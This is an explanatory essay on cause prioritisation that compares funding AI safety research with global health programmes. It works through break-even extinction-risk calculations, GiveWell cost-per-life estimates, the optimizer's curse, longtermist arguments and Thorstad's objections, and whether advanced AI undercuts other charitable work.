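Judgement is more useful when the question is precise. A funder could ask several people separately by what share doubling the field's resources would reduce the extinction risk from AI, and what they expect the extra researchers to produce. The people who know the work best often earn their living from it, so the group should include outsiders with no stake in the answer.

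Global health has better evidence about what works, but it is still incomplete. Malaria has not declined despite more than $1 billion of GiveWell funding for prevention, and GiveWell (2026) plans to study why. The programmes may still have saved many lives, since malaria might otherwise have increased. To estimate their effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the programmes.

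### Safety work that does harm

Some AI safety work could increase the danger. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, so the developer earns more money and can build the next model sooner. Tests that reveal what a model can do may help its developer improve it. People who train in safety may also later take jobs in capability research.

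A reader of Muehlhauser's post wrote that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI became a leader in the AI race that many safety researchers want to slow. Its other backers later invested far more, so it might have grown just as fast without the grant. 80,000 Hours reports that some grantmakers regret other grants they consider harmful, including funding for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

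A funder can ask whether developers would pay for the work themselves. They will probably develop a profitable technique anyway, so a grant brings forward both its safety benefits and its commercial ones. Work with little commercial value, such as checking whether a company has followed its own safety rules, is less likely to speed up commercial development and less likely to happen without a donor. It can still backfire, for example by making a dangerous system look safe.

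### What it costs to save a life

To compare AI safety with global health, a funder needs to know how much it costs to save a life through global health programmes. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) says the organisation directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life. This is an upper limit on the average cost, because the total includes grants for other purposes, while the lives counted come only from grants that aim mainly to reduce deaths.

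The cost of saving a life varies by programme. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) puts it at $3,000 for seasonal malaria drugs in Nigeria, the same figure that 80,000 Hours uses. A monthly course costs $1.37, and the average child receives 4.4 courses, so a season costs about $6 per child and $3,000 covers about 500 children. The malaria season accounts for 70% of the year's malaria deaths, and the drugs prevent an estimated 46% of those, or about 32% of the year's total. They would save one life per 500 children if malaria otherwise killed about 6 in every 1,000 a year. GiveWell also adjusts for what other funders would do.

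An extra dollar does less good than the average dollar. GiveWell reports that its grants in 2025 averaged 16 times the benchmark, while its bar was 8 times. A grant at the bar did about half as much good per dollar as the average grant, so it may have cost up to about $10,000 to do as much good as saving one life. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a bar of $100 per year of healthy life, which is $6,000 per death averted if each child saved gains sixty such years.

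In August 2026 The Economist reported that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years, as new donations pay for the cheapest programmes. A range of $5,000 to $15,000 therefore covers the current cost and a plausible increase. All these figures are approximate, and GiveWell (2025) calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally.

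### A break-even calculation for people alive today

Nobody knows how far $1 billion would reduce extinction risk, but a funder can calculate how far it would have to:

> break-even reduction in risk = (budget ÷ cost per life) ÷ world population

If saving a life through global health programs costs $5,000, then $1 billion saves 200,000 people. With 8.3 billion people alive, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves as many in expectation if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 41,500. If saving a life costs $15,000, global health programs save about 67,000 people with the same money, and AI safety spending matches that by cutting the risk by 0.0008 percentage points.

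GiveWell's programmes mostly save young children, who lose more years when they die than the average person would. Suppose a child loses 60 years and the average person alive today would lose 40 in an immediate extinction. If extinction came 20 years from now, the average loss for today's population might be about 25 years, because some would already have died and the rest would have fewer years left.

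| What the funder counts | Break-even at $5,000 per life | Break-even at $15,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 0.0024 points | 0.0008 points |
| Years of life, with extinction now | 0.0036 points | 0.0012 points |
| Years of life, with extinction in 20 years | 0.0058 points | 0.0019 points |

Some analysts also discount later years of life. *MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion, in QALYs* uses a rate of 3% a year, so a young child's death counts as a loss of about 25 healthy years. At that rate, an adult with 40 years left would lose about 23. Discounting therefore removes most of the difference between counting lives and counting years if extinction is immediate. If extinction comes later, discounting raises the break-even, because the deaths prevented are further in the future than the children's.

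The calculation leaves out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. If the same $1 billion also made these less likely, it would need to reduce extinction risk by less for AI safety to break even. The calculation also leaves out illness, poverty and future generations.

### Whether $1 billion could reach the break-even

How hard it is to achieve a reduction of 0.0024 percentage points depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction from AI is 3%, the median among experts in the 2022 tournament, $1 billion has to remove 0.08% of the risk. If the chance is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, the same money has to remove about 0.6% of the risk, nearly eight times as large a share.

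The size of the field also matters. If the field already spends $2 billion a year, another $1 billion is 0.58 of a doubling. With a 3% risk and logarithmic returns, a one-year doubling would have to remove about 0.14% of the risk for the grant to break even. If the field grew to $10 billion a year, the same $1 billion would be only 0.14 of a doubling, and a doubling would have to remove nearly 0.6% of the risk.

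McAleese guesses that an extra year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is about 400 times the break-even figure. But that guess covers a whole year of the field's work, and the next $1 billion may do less than the average. Other people could defend figures hundreds of times lower. Researchers cannot settle the matter with a trial, as they did for bed nets, because they cannot compare worlds that received a grant with worlds that did not.

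The best a funder can do is to split the effect into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a $1 billion research programme has a 20% chance of producing a method that works on very advanced systems. If it does, there is a 50% chance that developers adopt it in time, and it then removes 1% of a 3% risk:

> 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.01 × 3% = 0.003 percentage points

This is just above the break-even at $5,000 per life. Halving any one of the estimates would reduce the result to 0.0015, which is below the break-even at $5,000 per life but still above the break-even at $15,000.

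The possibility of harm can also change the answer. If the programme also has a 10% chance of speeding up AI enough to add 0.01 percentage points of risk, its expected benefit falls from 0.003 to 0.002 points. A funder who counts only present lives and pays $5,000 for each life saved would then prefer global health.

A low break-even does not prove that AI safety is the better choice, though it is often mistaken for proof. People have little intuition for the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 percentage points, and either can sound like a cautious guess. The break-even is useful because a funder can see from it what they would have to believe, and two funders can compare the steps in the calculation to find where they disagree.

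### Why the best-looking option usually disappoints

A funder who picks the project with the highest of many uncertain estimates will usually achieve less than expected. That project tends to be either good or greatly overestimated, and is often both. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose a funder is comparing ten projects that would each do 10 units of good per $1,000. The funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 units, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. The highest estimate will be about 13 on average. If the standard deviation is 10 units, the highest will be about 25, although the projects are no better. If ten precise estimates are for health projects and ten noisy ones are for AI projects, a funder who picks the highest estimate will usually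 choose an AI project, even though all twenty are equally good.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it, and to move the noisier estimates further. For errors that follow a bell curve, the formula is:

> corrected estimate = prior average + weight × (estimate − prior average)
>
> weight = true spread² ÷ (true spread² + error²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the projects' real values, and the error is the standard deviation of the estimate's errors. Suppose a funder expects projects to average 10 units with a true spread of 5. A health project has an estimate of 16 and an error of 2, so the estimate gets a weight of 0.86, the average of 10 gets the rest, and the corrected estimate is about 15. An AI project has an estimate of 40 and an error of 15, so its estimate gets a weight of only 0.1 and the corrected estimate is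 13. After the correction, the health project is slightly ahead.

The result depends on the true spread. A funder who thinks this spread is much larger, say 30, gives the AI estimate a weight of 0.8 and corrects it only to 34, while the health estimate hardly changes. People who believe some causes are hundreds of times better than others will therefore accept a high estimate for AI safety more readily than people who think most good projects are roughly alike, even if both apply the correction properly.

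More evidence reduces the error in an estimate, so the estimate needs less correction. Trials had found that vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by 19% on average. GiveWell re-examined the supplements and now estimates a reduction of 1% to 11% in the modern settings it studied. It still rates its latest grant for the programme at 25 times the benchmark, partly because it can now direct the money to where the supplements are likely to do the most good.

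An AI safety funder cannot measure the final outcome in this way, but it can still test the steps leading to it. Before making a grant, it can write down how many researchers it expects the project to train, or which developers it expects to adopt a method and by when. Two years later, it can compare these predictions with the results and adjust its estimates for similar projects. A second team can also make its own estimate without seeing the first, since it is unlikely to repeat the same random errors.

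## Deciding how much future generations and small probabilities count

If only people alive today count, $1 billion of AI safety work does as much good as the same amount spent on global health when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points. If everyone who might ever live counts, a cut thousands of times smaller could be enough. A funder therefore has to decide whether people who do not yet exist matter, how many of them to expect, and how far to trust a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number.

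### The longtermist case

Longtermism treats effects on the far future as a main consideration in deciding what to do now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger view, that these effects matter most when making the most important decisions, such as where to give money or which career to choose. They count anything more than about a century away as the far future. Their case has four premises.

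One assumption is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails if welfare counts for even slightly less with each passing year. At a discount of 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and an endless future of constant size would be worth about 100 years of the present. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount, but economists are more divided. A flat reduction, which doesn't grow over time, weakens the argument much less. In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023), Bernard notes that someone who valued every future life at 1% of a present one could still think the future immensely valuable.

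The next premise is that the expected number of future people is vast. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper calculates that if humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Greaves and MacAskill use this as their most cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings. Small chances of a huge future greatly raise such averages, while a 50% chance of no future people only halves them.

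The argument also depends on some actions having lasting effects. Most effects fade or become impossible to predict, but extinction is permanent. A regime that used AI to stay in power might last as long as civilisation.

Finally, such actions have to do more good per dollar than the best alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. With 100 trillion lives at stake, $100 saves the equivalent of 100 lives. The same $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, at their figure of $4,000 per life.

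They admit that no hard evidence supports the 1%. AI safety also received far less money when they wrote. Coefficient Giving was spending under $30 million a year on it, less than a thirtieth of what it expects to commit in 2026. If funding for the whole field had grown by the same factor and returns were logarithmic, $100 would now save about 3 lives instead of 100. That is still more than 100 times as many as the same money would save if spent on bed nets.

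That claim is about how to spend the next dollar. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney likewise find in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. A donor with $1 million can act on this minimal form, but a parliament would need a further argument before moving a large share of its budget.

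Moving from what would be best to what people ought to do also requires an argument. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is small, people ought to choose something close to the best option. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. His objection has less force for a donor who has already decided how much to give, since the sacrifice is the same whichever charity receives the money.

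### Which population ethics the case needs

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The total view in population ethics adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, the war that kills everyone is many times worse because it also prevents all later lives, assuming those lives would be good on average. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born lose nothing, so killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 99%.

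Greaves and MacAskill's argument about extinction therefore relies on the total view or something close to it, but their argument about AI-controlled futures does not. A large population might exist whether or not a dictator or a misaligned AI took lasting control, and on nearly every view it is better for those people to live well than badly. The second argument holds even for someone who expects the future to be bad overall.

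That argument's weakness is that control might not last. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift in longtermists' focus over the past decade, from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. It calls the shift puzzling, because it seems extremely hard for people now to predictably affect the world in trillions of years. A longtermist has to choose between focusing on extinction, which is certainly permanent but whose badness depends on a disputed theory, and focusing on concentration of power, which is bad on almost any theory but may be temporary.

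### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the total view for the sake of argument and objects to the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

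> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value plus the expected value of the rest, which comes to v ÷ r:

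> gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk doesn't change the project's value, because a higher risk gives the project more to remove but also shortens the future it protects. Removing 10% of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%.

People who believe that humanity will always face great danger have less reason than optimists to fund a project that cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 50 years of expected survival when the risk is 2% per century, but only five years when it is 20%.

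The objection applies even to Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure of a hundred trillion lives, which is equivalent to 10,000 centuries of ten billion lives each. If the risk from all sources stayed at 20% per century, surviving this century would secure only five centuries in expectation, or 50 billion lives. Each $100 of AI safety work would then save 0.05 lives, about twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets. If the field's growth had also cut returns thirtyfold, bed nets would save far more lives for the same money.

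According to a summary of *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, another paper by Thorstad, the underlying error is to count the whole potential future as the benefit of surviving one danger while ignoring later dangers.

Later centuries may be better than this one, with more people living longer lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing 10% of a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. These gains are larger, but far from astronomical. One reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that a civilisation spreading through space might grow much faster and then level off at more than a billion times its present value. Thorstad acknowledged that he had not modelled this.

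### A time of perils

The most promising reply drops the assumption that risk stays constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it gains the power to destroy itself and before it learns to control that power. Suppose the risk is r this century and then falls to 0.01% per century for good. Surviving this century now secures v ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000 centuries:

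> gain = f × r × v ÷ 0.0001

With r at 20% and f at 10%, the gain is 200 centuries' worth of value, 2,000 times as much as before. The present risk no longer cancels out, so the project is more valuable when that risk is higher.

The result depends on how soon the dangerous period ends and how low the risk then falls. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. It uses Thorstad's formula, which assumes the risk stays at 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

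| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 1% per century | Risk then falls to 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A long dangerous period removes nearly all the benefit, because humanity would probably not survive to the end of it. The risk also has to fall very far. If it fell twentyfold, to 1% per century, the project would still be worth at most two centuries.

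Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce risk thousands of times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, and an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could also travel between planets. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they rarely do when the benefits go mostly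 to other countries and later generations.

Some readers thought Thorstad was demanding too much evidence. One pointed out that humanity's long survival shows risk was low in the past. If it is high now, it might stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more likely. Another replied that new technologies could keep raising the risk, or make it rise and fall repeatedly. This exchange is a good reason not to set the chance of a lasting fall in risk near zero, but it does not support relying on one.

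### Whether safe AI would end the danger

Many people who work on AI safety expect AI itself to bring about the fall in risk. On this view, humanity has to get through the development of very capable AI only once. If the AI is safe, it will then defend people against pathogens, wars and any dangerous AI built later. *High risk, low reward* leaves this argument aside, but Thorstad wrote in the forum version that it becomes more important if the other arguments fail.

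The idea has some merit. Another reader of the forum post suggested that an AI able to kill people on several planets would, if aligned, also be able to protect them. Software does not age, and its owners can keep many identical copies in different places. But a protector would have to stop every attack. A risk of 0.01% per century means one failure in about a million years on average. By comparison, the oldest institution that Greaves and MacAskill mention, a school in Canterbury founded in 597, has lasted just over 14 centuries.

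Bernard breaks the argument into 18 premises. For the argument to hold, a safe AI must, among other things, be able to handle every other existential risk, including ones nobody has thought of. It must also stop dangerous rivals, remain aligned indefinitely and be kept from people who would misuse it. Some of these tasks may conflict. Preventing anyone from building a pathogen might require more surveillance than people would accept, and an AI strong enough to enforce safety for thousands of centuries could also keep a dictator in power.

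If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.56% chance of being right. At 90% each, the chance would be 15%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are linked. For example, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop a rival AI.

Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate until it far exceeds human ability. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he finds that many of the examples used to support this idea describe rapid improvement without offering evidence that it will happen. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make very capable systems more plausible than they were when he and Bernard wrote. They are much weaker evidence on whether such systems would stay safe,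 or whether governments would let them police the world.

Even a small chance that the risk will fall can account for most of the value of reducing it now, though. Suppose a funder gives a 1% chance to the risk falling to 0.01% per century after this one, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%. Removing 10% of this century's risk is then worth 200 centuries if the risk falls and 0.1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries. That is 21 times what it would be worth if the funder saw no chance of a fall, and about 95% of the expected value comes from the scenario with a 1% chance.

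### Small chances of vast gains

Philosophers call it fanaticism to be willing to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people who could have been saved will die.

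Most people would save the 1,000, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. But it is hard to find a sensible rule that permits it. Suppose someone with a guaranteed prize is offered a series of gambles, each with 99% of the previous chance of winning but ten times the prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning has fallen to one in a trillion. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the guaranteed prize to the final gamble must refuse at least one step. Beckstead and Thomas, whom Greaves and MacAskill cite, show that such refusals lead to other strange results, including extreme caution in some cases.

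If funders ignored any chance below a threshold, such as 1 in 1 billion, their decisions would depend on how the funding was divided. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is above the threshold. If 100,000 donors each gave $10,000 to the same programme, each would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference. They would all refuse to give, even though they all think the programme as a whole is worth funding.

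Greaves and MacAskill also argue that AI safety does not involve especially small probabilities, at least for society as a whole. People wear a helmet to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is ten times larger. This is a fair reply about the chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it does not address the separate chance that the future will be vast. Their middle estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, for instance, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. A funder who is uneasy about tiny probabilities can still support AI safety, but should check whether the case for it holds without such scenarios.

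### How risk aversion changes the ranking

A funder can reject expected value without ignoring small chances, by giving extra weight to avoiding bad results. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' research on causes and uncertainty, Clatterbuck (2024) reported that risk aversion sometimes strengthens the case for reducing existential risk and sometimes favours global health and other causes, depending on what the funder wants to avoid.

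A funder may want above all to avoid terrible outcomes for the world. Extinction is about the worst such outcome, so this preference makes preventing it more valuable. If a funder gives such outcomes three times their normal weight, work on extinction risk needs to reduce that risk by only about a third as much to match global health work. Greaves and MacAskill mean this kind of caution when they say that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case.

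Another funder may want to avoid spending money that achieves nothing. Suppose this funder values a project by the square root of the lives it saves, so that saving 100 times as many people counts only ten times as much. Saving 200,000 people from malaria scores about 447. An AI safety programme with a 0.003% chance of preventing extinction scores less than 3 if it protects the 8.3 billion people alive today, and 300 if it protects 100 trillion people. The malaria programme scores higher in both cases, although the AI programme saves 15,000 times as many lives in expectation in the second. The AI programme would score higher only if it protected even more people.

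Many donors want to have made a difference, but that desire is harder to defend as concern for other people. A child who needs a bed net, or a person who would die in a catastrophe, gains nothing from the donor's confidence that the money worked. This gives public bodies in particular a reason to care more about how the world turns out than about their own record.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

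Every action changes the distant future in ways nobody can foresee. A shopping trip delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes who meets whom and which children are born. Greaves argued in 2016 that such effects do not matter for everyday decisions. There is no reason to think going to the shop is more likely than staying at home to lead to a tyrant's birth, so the two possibilities cancel out.

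In harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make AI more profitable and bring the catastrophe forward. In one scenario Clatterbuck describes, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that any effect is good. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected gain is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of what a success would achieve. If the chance of a good effect is really 45%, the project does the same amount of expected harm. A larger future increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so we can't use its size to determine which is more likely.

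Some philosophers conclude that a rational person should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One project is then better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. A funder who thinks a project's chance of a good effect is somewhere between 45% and 55% can't say that the project is better than doing nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. They also doubt that any reasonable range includes estimates low enough to make bed nets the better choice, but they are less sure of this and list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

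Giving out bed nets also has uncertain long-run effects. Saving a child's life affects family size, economic growth and politics for generations, and nobody knows whether those distant effects are good or bad overall. A funder who cares about the far future and feels clueless about AI safety should therefore feel clueless about malaria too. Choosing malaria because its near-term benefits are well measured makes sense only if the funder has a reason to set the distant effects aside. For AI safety, the practical response is to prefer work with a clear mechanism and little chance of backfiring. Funding research into which interventions help may also be worthwhile if later funders will act on the results.

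### If only present people count

The table compares what $1 billion of AI safety work would achieve under different assumptions. It assumes ten billion lives in each future century. The same money would save about 200,000 people if spent on global health at $5,000 per life.

| What the funder counts | Lives, if the work cuts extinction risk by 0.003 points | Lives, if it cuts the risk by 0.0003 points |
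|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Future lives too, discounted at 1% a year | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| All future lives, with a 20% risk every century | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| All future lives, with risk falling to 0.01% | 3 billion | 300 million |

If the work cuts the risk by 0.003 points, AI safety comes out ahead in every row, though only slightly when the funder counts only present people. If it cuts the risk by 0.0003 points, global health comes out ahead in every row except the last. In that case, the choice between the two causes depends on whether the funder expects the time of perils to end.

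Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, reached a similar result by counting only the next 120 to 180 years. According to Clatterbuck, projects that cut existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion were roughly comparable with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Projects that cut it by much more were 10 to 50 times better. Under the most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible, the AI and other existential risk projects were still only about 100 times better. Campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well in every plausible scenario, given Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer.

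The case for AI safety can be strong even if future generations don't count, but the claim that it outweighs everything else depends on counting them. Counting only present people also changes how dangers rank. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is then a tenth as bad as extinction, rather than a tiny fraction. On the superforecasters' estimates, that raises the priority of nuclear war relative to AI.

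Counting future generations may change views on delaying AI even more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book on superintelligence urged caution, now makes a case for cautious acceleration in a working paper that considers only existing people, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). Delay could mean that cures arrive too late for some of them. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the population. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all those deaths, which is a large assumption, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as died because of it. McAleese guesses that each extra year of research would cut the risk by one point, which would only just justify the delay. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, a cut of 0.00006 points would be enough. Research that makes AI safer without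 slowing it down is attractive on either view, but the case for a long pause is much stronger if future generations count.

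## Reassessing work on other problems in the light of AI

The comparisons so far have valued bed nets, vaccines and animal campaigns as if AI would change little. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade or two has to revise those values, because a programme that pays off in 2045 may deliver something AI would have provided anyway, or that nobody will need by then. A project loses priority if AI removes its benefits (it is undercut) or if the project keeps its benefits but AI work does more good (it is outweighed). Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined the claim that AI undercuts almost everything else, which people defend with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a cautious argument.

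### "Aligned AI will solve the other problems"

On the optimistic view, a superintelligence with good goals will eradicate malaria, end factory farming and deal with the other threats to humanity. If so, working on these problems today would duplicate what machines will soon do better.

Even if advanced AI will solve other global problems, they will continue until it arrives, and five years of fewer deaths or less suffering are worth having. The Rethink Priorities team also points out that the same reasoning implies that AI will solve AI safety. But somebody has to align the first such system before it can help with anything, so this reply works better against prioritising later AI problems, such as how to govern space.

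A more serious difficulty is that many problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. Excellent treatments for HIV exist, but American aid cuts have removed much of the money and staff that delivered them, and one estimate is that the cuts will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). Companies that use AI to find drugs will still look mainly for profitable ones unless somebody pays them to look for others. An AI system that obeys human laws would also have to wait for people to change any laws that prevent it from acting. And a system aligned with what most people want today might make factory farming more efficient, since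 most people buy its products.

To judge how far AI could solve a problem without help, a funder can list the kinds of progress the problem requires: technical, economic, legal and cultural. AI is already good at technical work, but it is much less clear that it can change a culture or pass a law. The funder should also ask whether anyone will use AI to make the problem worse. This is more likely with factory farming, where meat companies have a strong reason to use AI to defend their business, than with malaria, from which no industry profits.

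### "Misaligned AI will make them irrelevant"

Pessimists argue that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone, so a child saved from malaria this year will die in the catastrophe anyway.

How much the risk of an AI catastrophe reduces the value of saving a child's life depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 20 years. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years can then expect to live 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 56 years, so saving the child does about 7% less good than it would without the risk. If the chance is 50%, it does a third less good. Saving children's lives would seem pointless only to someone who was almost certain that a catastrophe would come soon.

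Like an AI catastrophe, nuclear war could wipe out the benefits of most other work, yet hardly anyone concludes that preventing it is the only thing worth doing. Ord's estimate of existential risk is a hundred times higher for AI than for nuclear war, which is a good reason to give AI more resources, but not all of them. Some AI catastrophes would leave people alive under a lasting tyranny, or leave far more animals in factory farms, and work on institutions and animal welfare could make these outcomes less likely.

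### "Disruption will make present plans obsolete"

The cautious argument is that AI will change prices, politics and institutions so much that no plan made today will make sense afterwards, and that a funder should therefore save its money and plan again once the new conditions are clear.

If the funder waits, experienced staff will leave, and it may find nobody to advise it when it is ready to act. Some knowledge will also stay useful, such as whether hens can suffer and what makes them suffer. If AI is as likely to help a plan as to spoil it, the uncertainty is not by itself a reason to drop the plan.

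The upheaval may also be slow and uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A study of clinics in a poor country is wasted if AI transforms the clinics next year, but could be excellent value if that takes 20 years. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or a single government ruling the world. None of this happened, and ordinary diplomacy remained important throughout. One failed forecast is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to assign some probability to a future in which today's plans still work.

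The argument also counts against AI safety work. A law written for the models of 2026 may not fit those of 2030, and a safety technique can become useless if developers change how they build systems. Even if malaria work were pointless, the case for AI safety work would still require evidence that it achieves something.

Work on other problems may also improve the AI transition. Disease surveillance and the international agreements behind it would give governments practice in the cooperation an AI emergency might require. Animal advocates might influence the values developers give their AI systems. Such effects are plausible but hard to measure, and a charity could claim them for almost any project.

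### Undercut or merely outweighed

Some readers replied that the Rethink Priorities team had refuted an unimportant claim. One agreed that a lot of other work looks about as valuable as before, but thought AI work was almost always more important. Another worried that people would ask whether their current work was useless, when they should ask whether they could do far more good elsewhere.

Clatterbuck answered that the team had chosen a manageable question and knew it was not the only important one. But Clatterbuck doubted that AI work generally outweighs other work. There may be large opportunities in factory farming or climate change where AI will help little, and AI could make some other projects more valuable. The choice also depends on what other funders are doing and on what a person is good at.

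The critics are right that a project can withstand the undercutting arguments and still be a poor choice. If AI removes 7.5% of the benefit, $1 billion of malaria work saves the equivalent of 185,000 people instead of 200,000. AI safety work saves 250,000 present lives in expectation if it cuts extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points, and 25,000 if the cut is a tenth as large. With or without the adjustment, malaria work saves fewer lives than the first estimate and far more than the second. The adjustment can change which cause ranks higher when the estimates are close, or when a project's benefits come so late that AI could remove most of them. It is more often useful for choosing projects within a cause.

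AI changes the value of some projects more than others, because some produce benefits next year and others in 30 years, and because it makes some of them more valuable. One reader suggested, as a compromise, reducing the value of all other work by 50% to 90%, but a flat reduction would be wrong for many projects.

### A procedure for adjusting a project

A funder can make the adjustment in four steps:

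1. Write down when the project's benefits arrive.
2. Describe a few AI scenarios, with probabilities that add up to 100%.
3. For each scenario, estimate how much of the original benefit remains. The figure is below 1 if AI solves the problem or cuts the benefits short, and above 1 if AI makes the work more useful.
4. Multiply each figure by its probability and add the results.

> adjusted value = original value × (p₁ × m₁ + p₂ × m₂ + …)

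Here p is the probability of a scenario and m is the share of the benefit that remains in that scenario. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Bed nets last about three years. If there is a 15% chance that AI removes half of their benefit in that time, they keep 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 92.5%, of their expected value. If another programme has equal benefits in each of 30 years, but there is a 60% chance that AI makes it pointless after year 10, it has a 40% chance of delivering all its benefits and a 60% chance of delivering a third of them. It therefore keeps 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓, or 60%, of its expected value.

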